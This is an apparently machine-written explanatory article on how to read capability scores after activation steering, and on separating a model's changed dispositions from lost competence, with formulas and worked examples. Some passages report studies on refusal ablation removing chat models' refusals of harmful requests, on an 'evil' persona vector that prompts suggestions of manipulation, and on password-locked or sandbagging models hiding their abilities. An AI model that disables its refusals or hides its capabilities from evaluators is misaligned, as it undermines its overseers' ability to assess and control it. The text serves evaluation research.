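# Evaluating steering interventions that change both a model's dispositions and its competence

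## What steering is and why its scores are ambiguous

Steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining. The model turns text into long lists of numbers, processes them in stages and turns the result back into text. Steering alters the numbers partway through. Researchers use it to make models more honest, less flattering or less likely to refuse, and they usually run a few standard tests afterwards to see whether the model still works. The scores often change, and it is often unclear what the change means.

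Suppose an engineer steers a model to be more cautious and then gives it a knowledge test of 1,000 four-option questions. The model got 700 right before steering and now gets 600. It may have replied "I'm not certain" to 150 questions, 100 of which it would otherwise have answered correctly. Or it may have answered all 1,000, as it did before, and got 100 more of them wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score |
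|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 700 | 300 | 0 | 70% |
| After steering, if the model answers less | 600 | 250 | 150 | 60% |
| After steering, if the model knows less | 600 | 400 | 0 | 60% |

If the model answers less often, the engineer has changed its disposition, meaning what it tends to do in a given kind of situation. Some papers call this "propensity", including *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which uses "capability" for what a system can do. If the model has lost knowledge, the engineer has damaged its competence, meaning what it would succeed at if it tried. The percentage alone can't distinguish the two. An engineer who kept the transcripts could start to separate them by counting the declined questions, but some doubt would remain, because a model that has lost the answer to a question may also correctly decline to answer it.

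### How a steering vector works

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the numbers. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) experiments on four small open models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Each list is a point in 4,096-dimensional space, and the difference between two points is a direction. Steering relies on the assumption that some of these directions correspond to things people have words for, such as flattery or refusal.

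A widely used recipe for finding a direction comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They worked with seven behaviours, among them corrigibility, which is roughly a willingness to let developers change the model. Their raw material was questions with two answers. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang; answer A consents and answer B does not. They ran the model on the question with the consenting letter attached, ran it again with the other letter, recorded the activations at the letter both times, and subtracted. The average of these differences over many questions is the steering vector:

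v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here N is the number of pairs, and hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are activations from the same layer. hᵢ⁺ comes from the example in the i-th pair that shows the behaviour, and hᵢ⁻ from the one that does not. Both examples contain the same question, so most of the question's contribution cancels out.

The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, intended or not, and does not separate tendencies from skills. Panickssery and colleagues saw activations cluster by answer letter as well as by behaviour, so if the answer showing the behaviour were always labelled A, the vector would partly represent the letter A. Similarly, if the cautious examples used to build a caution vector were also vague, the vector would partly represent vagueness too.

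To steer, the researcher adds the vector back in while the model is producing its answer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is a token's activations at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and h′ is the altered activations passed to the next layer. The steering strength is α. A positive α strengthens the behaviour, a negative α weakens it, and zero leaves the activations unchanged. Panickssery and colleagues prompted Llama 2 7B Chat for an opinion on eating only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector at α = 2, the output described this as a great idea, while at α = −2 it included warnings about sugar, calories and fat.

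The value of α means little by itself, since the effect depends on how large the push αv is next to the activations it lands on. Raj therefore also reports a ratio,

η = |α| ‖v‖ / r

where ‖v‖ is the length of the vector after rescaling and r is the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer. The ratio can get large. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined an earlier experiment that steered a model along a direction linked to unfamiliar names, with a push about twice as long as the activations themselves. At that strength the model declined to answer nearly every question about films, songs or players it did not recognise. But when Che and Li set the same internal feature to values that it takes on ordinary text, the model declined hardly more often than before. A hard enough push can apparently produce a behaviour by a route that the model does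 not normally use, which is one more reason for care in reading the results.

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way to build one. A second model writes pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation), one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The target model answers questions under both prompts, and the vector is the difference between its average activations in the two conditions. Lambert gives the example of a vector for "evil" applied at increasing strengths (α). At α = 0.5, the model's advice gets slightly less ethical. At 1.5, the model suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5, it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm.

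Refusal ablation edits a model's activations or weights to remove the component associated with refusing requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that this stopped 13 open chat models from refusing many harmful requests, and reported little effect on their other abilities.

### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting changes the text that a model reads. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, which changes its weights, the stored numbers it computes with. Both can shift the same dispositions as steering. Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the corrigible answer on 50 test questions. It was 0.57 for the unmodified model, 0.79 with a system prompt asking for corrigibility, 0.83 with the steering vector and 0.93 with both. They also had GPT-4 rate free-form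 answers from the smaller 7B model on a ten-point scale. Steering raised the corrigibility rating from 2.8 to 4.7, and fine-tuning raised it to 6.5.

The techniques differ in the form of the push. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write one step of a model's computation as Wh + b, where h represents what the model is processing, W is a table of weights and b is a fixed list of numbers. Fine-tuning can change W, which makes the size and direction of the push depend on h. Basic steering changes only b, so it adds the same αv wherever the researcher applies it, whether or not the question calls for caution.

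Steering is convenient because its strength can be adjusted directly, which a prompt's cannot, and because it can work without the training run that fine-tuning needs. But these advantages don't make its results cleaner. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two of Google's Gemma models. Any activation-steering method that produced more of the target behaviour than a model-written prompt also produced larger side effects overall. The cautious model's scores would be ambiguous in the same way if the engineer had instead prompted it to "answer only when you are sure".

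### What a steering study measures

A steering study normally reports a target score and one or more capability scores. The target score measures the behaviour researchers set out to change. It may be the probability of a particular answer, as in the corrigibility figures above, or a grade for free-form text. A capability score comes from a test meant to measure competence, and researchers include it to check for damage. They often find some. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method of honesty steering lowered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a knowledge test by about 16 percentage points, while compassion steering by the same method lowered it by 4.

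Another model, acting as judge, usually grades free-form text. It either grades one response against written criteria or picks the better of two. Yang and colleagues, for example, have their judge give 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly a response expresses the target concept, and grade fluency and relevance on similar scales. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. They also tested whether judges favor longer responses by padding lists with restated items. Two of the three judge models preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Those judges are long out of date, but length bias is still a concern with steering, which can change the length and tone of a model's responses along with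 the trait under study.

Three tests come up again and again as side checks.

- MMLU, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.
- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, asks grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic.
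- TruthfulQA, from Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, asks 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror.

These tests score "I don't know" differently, which causes much of the ambiguity. Hendrycks and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and taking the highest. A model cannot decline under that rule, although steering may still shift the probabilities. Lambert describes a newer practice in which the model writes out its reasoning and must end with a set phrase containing the letter. A response without that phrase, such as a polite refusal, generally counts as wrong. Steering could therefore lower a model's score on one version of MMLU but not on another, without changing what the model knows.

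Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that declining to answer, where possible, earns nothing on MMLU or GSM8K. A blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average, so the cautious model in the invented example would have got about 38 of the 150 questions it declined right if it had guessed at random. More generally, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

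Caution can raise a model's score on TruthfulQA. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that answered "No comment" to every question would get a perfect truthfulness score. They therefore graded informativeness as well. The best model they tested in 2021 was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A study that reports truthfulness alone could find that steering towards caution lowers a model's MMLU score and raises its TruthfulQA score, even though the model's knowledge has not changed. Yang and colleagues classify TruthfulQA as a measure of safety and reliability rather than capability, which seems right.

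Declining to answer is only the easiest side effect to notice. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others, across 67 behaviours and three models, and found that steering rarely changes only the intended behaviour. Any of these side effects might change a capability score, including ones that nobody was measuring.

### Two ways to misread a score

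An evaluator can mistake a changed disposition for lost competence. When a model's score falls from 70% to 60%, an engineer may report that steering destroyed some of the model's knowledge, when the model still has that knowledge and is only less disposed to use it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues more generally that some failures occur because a propensity distorts an AI system's decisions, even though the system is capable enough to succeed. The mistake may lead the engineer to discard a useful intervention. It is more serious when the ability is dangerous, because an evaluator may report that the ability is gone when the model still has it and will use it under a different prompt.

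The opposite error is to mistake lost competence for a changed disposition. Xu and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a prompt asks for a short restaurant review and the damaged output is "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##". It would be odd to credit the model with a favourable opinion of the restaurant because the output contains "wonderful". Milder damage is harder to spot. Suppose a researcher steers a model away from deception and the judge then finds fewer lies. The model may have become more honest, or it may still write fluent sentences but be too muddled to keep a false story straight over several turns. A judge that only counts lies would give it the same good score in both cases.

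## How disposition differs from competence

Evaluators need a definition of competence that does not reduce to a score if they are to distinguish an honest model from one that is too muddled to lie. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin defend a conditional definition, roughly that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed when it tried. Under this definition, how often the model tries, and in which situations, is a matter of disposition.

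### The conditional account

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may botch a sentence but still know the grammar. Harding and Sharadin apply the distinction to models, using the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the skill. For a model, the equivalents of bad lighting include an unhelpful prompt or a poor method of picking each next word. Harding and Sharadin call such things background conditions.

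On a simple definition, a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin reject this because a model can get things right by coincidence. For example, a model told to output 57 whatever the question gives the right answer to 23 + 34 without adding the numbers. They therefore define a model as able to do X if, under some set of background conditions and reliably across questions, its output succeeds at X whenever aiming at X is the best explanation of that output.

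They also offer a test for the "aiming" part. The answer should change when the question changes in a way that matters, such as replacing 23 with 24, but not when the change doesn't matter, such as rewriting "23 + 34" as "the sum of 23 and 34". The model that outputs 57 on command fails this test because it would still output 57 if the numbers changed. A wrong answer can pass, since a model may attempt a sum and get it wrong. The evaluator discards outputs that are not attempts and scores the rest.

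In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) look for a similar pattern inside the model. In "the chickens cross the road", the verb's form depends on whether the subject is plural, and adding a phrase that describes the chickens doesn't change it. A competent model should use the properties that determine the right answer and ignore the others. Davies and colleagues alter a model's internal representation of each property and check whether its predictions change when they should. This test is closer to Chomsky's notion of competence because it concerns what the model relies on as well as whether it succeeds.

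### Five hard cases

Before applying the conditional account to steering, an evaluator has to decide what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating anything that stays fixed across all evaluations as part of it. In the five cases below, the evaluator tests the model with steering on, so the vector, the layer and the steering strength α stay fixed. What else has to stay fixed depends on the case.

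A model that declines to answer is the easiest. "I'm not certain" comes out the same whether the question is about Peru or photosynthesis, so it does not count as an attempt. The cautious model in the earlier example attempted 850 questions and got 600 right, which is 71%, against 70% before steering. That looks like intact knowledge, but it leaves out the 150 questions that the model skipped, and Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence gets weaker as the evaluator discards more outputs. A better check is to put those 150 to the steered and unsteered models again, with the same scoring rule and no option to decline. If the steered model now gets about 100 of them right, it had only become reluctant. (Two statistics, sensitivity and criterion, put numbers on this difference.)

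Playing an ignorant character is harder to recognise, because the model does answer and its answers vary with the question. Suppose a persona vector makes a model talk like a medieval farmer, and it blames malaria on bad air. The model could be failing to explain malaria or successfully imitating a farmer. An evaluator can test this with questions on which the two explanations predict different results. A medieval farmer should know when to sow barley but not what a protein is. The evaluator therefore holds difficulty fixed, by choosing questions that the unsteered model answers equally well, and varies only whether the character would know the answer. If the model also fails on barley, the character can't be the whole explanation. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes an artificial version of this case, in which models were trained to imitate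 weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. An evaluator without the password would see only the weaker model's performance.

A model steered to be terse may answer too briefly to reason. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) give the example of a chair and a coat that cost $13 together, where the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3, and a terse model might give it. Unlike a refusal, this is a genuine attempt. Harding and Sharadin say that letting a model write out its steps raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, not the chance that the model makes one. Still, their definition needs only one set of background conditions under which attempts reliably succeed, and room to work seems a fair condition to allow. The evaluator should compare the steered and unsteered models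 with the same amount of working, first asking both for a bare number and then giving both the same room for steps. If they score equally at equal length, steering has shortened the answers without harming the arithmetic. Each model has to write its own steps, because otherwise the test measures the competence of whoever wrote them.

The account gives the wrong result for incoherent text. The evaluator discards gibberish because it is not an attempt at anything, so a model that produces only gibberish never fails an attempt and would count as keeping all its abilities. Harding and Sharadin discuss a related problem, a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to try to produce hate speech. They suggest an amendment from the philosophy of action, under which there must be something the model could realistically do that would lead to success. How realistic an action is depends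 on how probable the model makes the outputs that would carry it out. A model reduced to gibberish gives a good essay almost no probability, so under this amendment it can't write one.

A steered model that fails to write the correct answer may still be able to identify it. Hu and Frank tested models on reasoning problems in two formats, either having the model write the answer or comparing the probabilities it gave to a fixed set of answers. Models did worse when they had to write, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training. Similarly, a steered model might give the right option the highest probability and yet be unable to write a sentence. To check for this, the evaluator asks the same question in both formats and compares the gap in performance with the unsteered model's gap, which may not be zero. The evaluator then has to specify which task the conclusion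 applies to. For example, a model that can pick out the right diagnosis but can't explain it has lost the competence to explain.

A model that no longer checks its work makes more mistakes, and its final answers don't show why. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) comes close to separating a loss of checking from a loss of ability. The team steered Llama 3.3 70B towards irrelevant topics, such as body positions while it was explaining probability. Sometimes the model broke off, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and started again. The researchers identified 26 internal features associated with these corrections and held them at zero. The share of responses containing a restart fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, while first attempts stayed about as good.

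A model that has stopped checking its drafts may still be able to find errors in them. To test this, the evaluator gives the steered and unsteered models the same flawed draft, the same instruction to look for errors and the same amount of space to do so. If the steered model finds the errors once told to look, it has only lost the habit of checking. If it looks and approves the draft while the unsteered model finds the errors, steering has also impaired its ability to find them.

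### Why more of a disposition is not always better

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* models competence and disposition with different mathematical functions. More competence never lowers the chance of success, but a disposition can be too strong or too weak. One of the paper's examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% bet is worth the most on average, at $15, compared with $10 for the certain option and $5 for the 1% bet. A model that is too risk-averse takes the certain $10, and one that is too risk-seeking takes the 1% chance of $500.

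For competence, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* uses the two-parameter logistic curve, a standard tool in psychological testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's competence, b is the question's difficulty, and the slope a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as θ passes b. That chance is one half when θ equals b and approaches 1 as θ increases further.

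For a disposition, θ is the strength of the tendency, and each question has an interval from a lower limit L to an upper limit U instead of a single difficulty:

P(success) = σ(a′(θ − L)) · σ(a′(U − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

where r = (U − L)/2 and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

The factor containing L is small when the model has too little of the disposition, and the factor containing U is small when it has too much. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes success exactly 1 at the midpoint. The adjusted slope a′ is steeper for narrow intervals, which keeps success close to one half at the limits.

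A model can be more biased on some questions than on others and still answer correctly. If a red pot holds $100 and a blue pot holds $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly, so the interval of acceptable bias is wider.

The competence curve is the limiting case in which θ cannot be too high. As U grows without bound while L, a and θ stay fixed, r grows too, so e^(1/r) approaches 1 and a′ approaches a. Both σ(a′(U − θ)) and σ(a′r) approach 1, because their arguments grow without bound. The limit is σ(a(θ − L)), the two-parameter curve with L as the difficulty.

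Suppose a question about bets has the interval [−2, 1] on a risk-aversion scale, with a = 1. The half-width r is 1.5, so a′ = e^(1/1.5) ≈ 1.95, and the divisor σ(a′r)² is about 0.90.

| Disposition θ | σ(a′(θ + 2)) | σ(a′(1 − θ)) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.949 | 0.949 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.980 | 0.875 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.997 | 0.500 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.125 | 0.14 |

Steering that moved the model's risk aversion from −0.5 to 2 would cut its chance of success from 1.00 to about 0.14, even if its competence did not change. An evaluator who fitted the competence curve to the same results would mistake this drop for a large loss of ability.

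The paper tests four dispositions: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on things one knows nothing about). For each, the researchers made about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that wrong answers should reflect a tendency rather than an inability. Two of each question's three options appeal to models biased in opposite directions, and no strongly biased model should choose the third. Twelve models answered under system prompts that pushed them to one of seven levels, from −3 to +3. For most pairings of model and disposition, the estimated disposition had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the prompted level. One exception was an Nvidia Nemotron model, which had a correlation of only 0.12 for extraversion.

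This design needs care with steering, because a damaged model might fail easy questions too, and the damage would then show up in the fitted formula as an odd disposition. The third option could help detect such damage, because a strongly biased model should avoid it, whereas a model answering at random would choose it about a third of the time.

The researchers also tested whether dispositions help to predict which questions a model will get right. They took 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, and had a model rate each one for 18 kinds of competence it might require and for the four dispositions. They then trained a classifier to predict success from these ratings and scored the classifier by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing. With the competence ratings alone, the average AUROC was between 0.67 and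 0.69, depending on how the prompt had pushed the model. Adding the rating for ultracrepidarianism raised it by a little under 0.02.

The researchers repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks that were not designed around these dispositions. Adding disposition ratings improved predictions by 0.019 on benchmarks the classifier had not seen in training, and by almost nothing on those it had. These small gains come from models pushed by prompts rather than by steering vectors, but they suggest that dispositions carry some information that competence ratings don't capture. They are weaker evidence for the interval formula, because the classifier did not use it.

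### Whether a language model can be said to try

The conditional account depends on the word "trying", and it isn't obvious that a language model tries to do anything. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which describes OpenAI's early programming model Codex, acknowledges that it is unclear how far such models have intentions. If "trying" has no clear meaning for a model, neither does "what it would do if it tried", and disposition becomes hard to distinguish from competence.

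The same paper's definition of capability supports a reply, because it does not mention mental states. It counts a model as capable of a task if someone can get the model to do it by rewording the prompt, fine-tuning on far less data than the original training used, or editing its internals, provided the technique draws on an existing ability rather than adding a new one. On this definition, to say that a steered model "isn't trying" is to predict that some modest change would restore its performance, such as a clearer instruction, the promise of a reward or a few training examples.

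The Codex researchers used this definition. When a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote buggier code than it did after a clean prompt, and telling it to write correct code helped only a little. They concluded that it was capable of better code than it was producing. They also considered whether unfamiliar input had made the model unable to write good code, but thought this unlikely because buggy code is common in the training data. This explanation is much harder to dismiss with steering, since strong steering can produce activations unlike any that occurred in training.

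Light training is probably the most powerful of these tools. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which studies models that hide what they can do, describes fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations as the most widely adopted approach. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* notes that this can fail. With enough examples, fine-tuning would also teach the ability instead of revealing it. Harding and Sharadin accept success after limited fine-tuning only as indirect evidence, because the fine-tuned model is, strictly speaking, a different model.

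The test is useful only if the evaluator leaves the steering vector on and looks for another way to restore performance. Setting α to zero always brings back the unsteered model's performance, so if that counted as passing, no steering vector could ever count as reducing competence, however garbled the output.

Whether to leave the steering vector on during an evaluation depends on what the evaluation is meant to find out. Harding and Sharadin consider a perfect content filter, which blocks every harmful output. The model can still produce harmful outputs, but the model and filter together can't. Likewise, a company that always runs its model with a vector on needs to know what the two can do together. Someone worried that a user will remove the vector needs to know what the model can do without it.

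McKenzie and colleagues came closest to a trial with steering left on. They added an instruction telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting. The steered model then tried to correct itself far more often, with the share of responses containing a restart rising from 7.4% to 31.7%. Its corrections were no more successful, since only about half of the restarts improved on the first attempt with or without the instruction. When they pasted the off-topic openings into an unsteered copy of the model, about 95% of its corrections succeeded.

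It is unclear whether the remaining gap reflects lost competence, because the judge model marked responses down for straying onto the steered topic as well as for answering badly. In one example, the corrected answer about probability scored 75 out of 100 because it still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which belongs to optics. A persistent tendency to bring in irrelevant material is arguably a disposition, and a model could have it while understanding probability perfectly well. Grading the mathematics separately from the digressions would help to show whether competence was lost.

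A failed prompt is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because another prompt might have worked. McKenzie and colleagues found that the relevance of a steered model's output depends heavily on the text it continues from. They scored steered continuations for relevance, using 447 episodes in which the model had successfully corrected itself. The average score was 8.7 when the steered model started from scratch, 30.4 when it continued from an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 for the text it wrote after its own corrections. Steering was on in all three conditions, so an evaluator who tried only the first would have badly underestimated what the steered model could do.

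The obvious next test is light training with the vector switched on, which McKenzie and colleagues list as future work. However, because the vector is constant, the model could learn to subtract it during training. Its success would then come from undoing the steering, and would be little evidence of what the steered model could do before training. An evaluator could check for this by switching the vector off afterwards. If the model had learned to cancel the vector, it should now behave as though steered in the opposite direction.

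## Why a capability score falls under steering

An evaluator often starts with a fallen capability score and has to work out what happened in the responses. There are six causes to check, and one steered model can show several at once.

| Cause | What would identify it |
|---|---|
| Incoherent text | The responses are garbled or repetitive, and most of the lost marks are on those responses |
| Wrong format | The response contains the right answer, but the scoring program misses it |
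| Refusal or abstention | The model declines, but gets many of the same questions right when it has to answer |
| Shorter reasoning | The model writes fewer steps, and the loss disappears when the steered and unsteered models write the same amount |
| Deliberately wrong answer | The model gives the right answer in another setting, or avoids it more often than guessing would |
| Lost access to knowledge | The model gives clear, well-formed wrong answers, and neither rewording nor repeated attempts bring back the right ones |

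A model that loses access to knowledge or becomes severely incoherent has lost competence, at least while the steering vector is applied. The other four causes can lower a score even when the model's knowledge is intact.

### Telling the causes apart

Format errors are the easiest to find, because the evaluator only has to re-mark saved responses. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotated activations instead of adding a vector, and scored answers to 100 GSM8K problems in two ways. The strict rule required a set format, and the flexible rule took the last number in the response. A steered Qwen model with 3 billion parameters often reached the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format, so its strict score was well below its flexible one. Its accuracy also fell on the other benchmarks at the same rotation angles, so format was only part of the problem.

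A steered model can also answer in the right format but choose by letter instead of content. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about social norms in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They then reassigned the letters and applied the same vectors. Under all five new assignments, steering pushed the models more towards the old letter than towards the intended meaning, although the reverse was true on another set of moral judgements. A vector that favours C whether or not C is right would lower an MMLU score. Shuffling the options and running the test again would reveal this bias.

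Detecting incoherent text requires a human reader or a judge model, because keyword searches miss it. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compares an independent judge with a program that searches for phrases such as "I cannot". Their labels matched on only half of the responses at the highest steering strength. Repetitive gibberish contains no refusal phrases, so the program counted it as a non-refusal.

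To tell whether refusals lowered a capability score, an evaluator has to count them on the capability test itself. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that refusal steering and some related interventions made models refuse harmless requests 10 to 18 percentage points more often, but changed MMLU and GSM8K scores little. An evaluator who saw the extra refusals and a lower score on some other test could easily, and wrongly, conclude that refusals caused the lower score.

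Steering can make responses longer or shorter. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, strong compassion steering by one method lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. The limit was 1,024, so many responses were probably cut off. On a test where the answer comes last, a truncated response would score zero even if its reasoning was good.

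A model with no knowledge left would still get about 25% on a four-option test by guessing. If the evaluator excludes responses with no valid answer, a score well below that suggests that the model can still identify the right answers and is avoiding them. The same strong compassion steering lowered a Llama model's MMLU score below 25%, but it also damaged coherence, so missing or garbled answers are a likelier explanation than deceit.

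A model that gives false answers only occasionally will stay above 25%. The evaluator can then use the method of MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's statements under pressure with the beliefs it reports otherwise. If the steered model answers correctly when asked neutrally but incorrectly on the test, it still has the knowledge.

Lost access to knowledge is the hardest cause to establish, because the evaluator has to rule out the others first. Repeated attempts help. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, had unsteered models answer each question six times, once by taking the most probable word at every step and five times with some randomness. One right answer shows that the model can still produce it. Six wrong answers are much weaker evidence that it can't, because a model that gives the right answer with probability p on each random attempt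 misses on all five with probability (1 − p)⁵, which is 44% when p is 0.15.

Rewording a question can also improve accuracy. Che and Li asked an unsteered Gemma model about the same things under two names, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, accuracy was 11 points higher with the common name, so the model had knowledge that it didn't use when asked with the rare name.

Comparing losses across subjects can also help explain why a score fell. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models to judge arguments by their logical form instead of their content. Scores on factual tasks fell sharply as steering suppressed content, while scores on formal logic often held up better. Garbled text or bad formatting would probably have lowered both, so the difference suggests that facts had become harder for the models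 to retrieve.

### An example with abstention

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. After steering, it declines 40 of them and gets 48 of the other 60 right. The evaluator then asks the 40 again, with the steering vector still on and no option to decline, and the model gets 21 right. The score has fallen by 22 points, from 70 to 48, but the number of questions the model can get right has fallen by only one, from 70 to 69.

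The steered model's accuracy on the questions it answered is 48 out of 60, or 80%. It would be tempting to report this as an improvement on 70%, but the model chose which questions to answer. It got 80% of those right and only 53% of the ones it had skipped, so it had mostly skipped questions it found harder. A fair comparison uses the same questions for both models. Suppose the unsteered model's 70 right answers were spread like this:

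| | Right before steering | Right after steering |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 questions the steered model answered | 49 | 48 |
| The 40 questions it declined | 21 | 21, when made to answer |
| All 100 | 70 | 69 |

On the 60 questions it answered, the steered model scored 80%, slightly below the 82% it scored before steering. Accuracy on answered questions can also hide a large loss of capability. A model that answered only the ten easiest questions and got eight right would also score 80%, even if it could no longer answer almost any of the others correctly.

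Forced answers include lucky guesses. With four options, blind guessing would get about 10 of the 40 right, so 21 is good evidence of knowledge, but some of the 21 may be guesses. The unsteered model's 70 includes guesses too. Comparing the answers one by one is useful because totals of 70 and 69 could result from 15 questions lost and 14 gained.

Real models do seem to skip questions selectively. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on 4,000 factual questions. Among the questions a model had got wrong in all six attempts, they classed a wrong answer as confident if the model had repeated it in at least four of the five random attempts, and as uncertain if it had done so in at most two. The table shows how many percentage points steering added to each group's abstention rate.

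| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain wrong answers | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident wrong answers | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Right answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Steering removed far more uncertain mistakes than right answers, but it left most confident mistakes in place. This change would tend to raise accuracy on answered questions even though the models had learned nothing. An ordinary right-or-wrong score would fall slightly because steering also removed a few right answers.

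### The Auto Steer study

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured a much larger fall in accuracy with Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a plain-English request into a steering edit. It generates examples that do and don't show the requested behaviour, finds internal features that distinguish them, and sets new values for those features.

The team wrote 14 requests, ten for everyday styles (such as funny, concise or educational) and four for behaviours relevant to safety (persuasive, emotional, authoritative and misleading). They took 171 MMLU questions, three from each of the 57 subjects, and told Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step before answering. They ran every combination of question and request in four conditions: no intervention, the request in the prompt, Auto Steer, and both together, for a total of 9,576 responses per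 model. GPT-4o-mini then rated each response on five-point scales for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour.

| Model | Condition | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | No intervention | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% |
| | Prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 53% |
| Llama 70B | No intervention | 3.09 | 4.94 | 86% |
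| | Prompting | 3.11 | 4.94 | 87% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |
| | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79% |

Results for individual requests differ widely from the averages. On the smaller model, steering for "educational" cut accuracy to 25%, no better than guessing, with a coherence score of 1.7. Accuracy was 32% for "humorous" and 33% for "emotional", with coherence scores of 1.4 and 1.8. Requests that suit an exam did much less harm, with accuracy at about 61% for "concise", "diplomatic" and "persuasive". On the larger model, "motivational" was among the worst, at 36%.

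Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as an error if it lacked the required answer tag. They found that missing tags correlated strongly with incoherent text, so some of the errors came from garbled responses and perhaps a few from formatting alone. The accuracy figures combine these with clear wrong answers. In one case they asked the model to be "misleading and ambiguous", and a wrong answer there may simply be the requested behaviour.

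Sprejer and colleagues go further and argue that steering disrupted the reasoning itself. They cite a correlation of about 0.3 between coherence and accuracy on both models. Accuracy was 30 to 35% for responses with a coherence of 1 and 70 to 90% for those with a coherence of 5. But the correlation is modest, and some of it comes from the scoring rule, which counts a missing tag as an error, because garbled responses are more likely to lack a tag. A better test would score the steered model by the probabilities it gives to the four answer letters, using the method of Hendrycks and colleagues.

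### Did steering or the traits cause the loss?

The study also examines whether the loss came from steering or from the traits themselves. A model made funnier might do worse at law questions regardless of how the researcher made it funnier. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that the steering mechanism was the main cause.

1. Prompting and Auto Steer asked for the same traits on the same questions.
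2. Prompting did not lower accuracy or coherence.
3. So showing the traits does not in itself lower accuracy or coherence.
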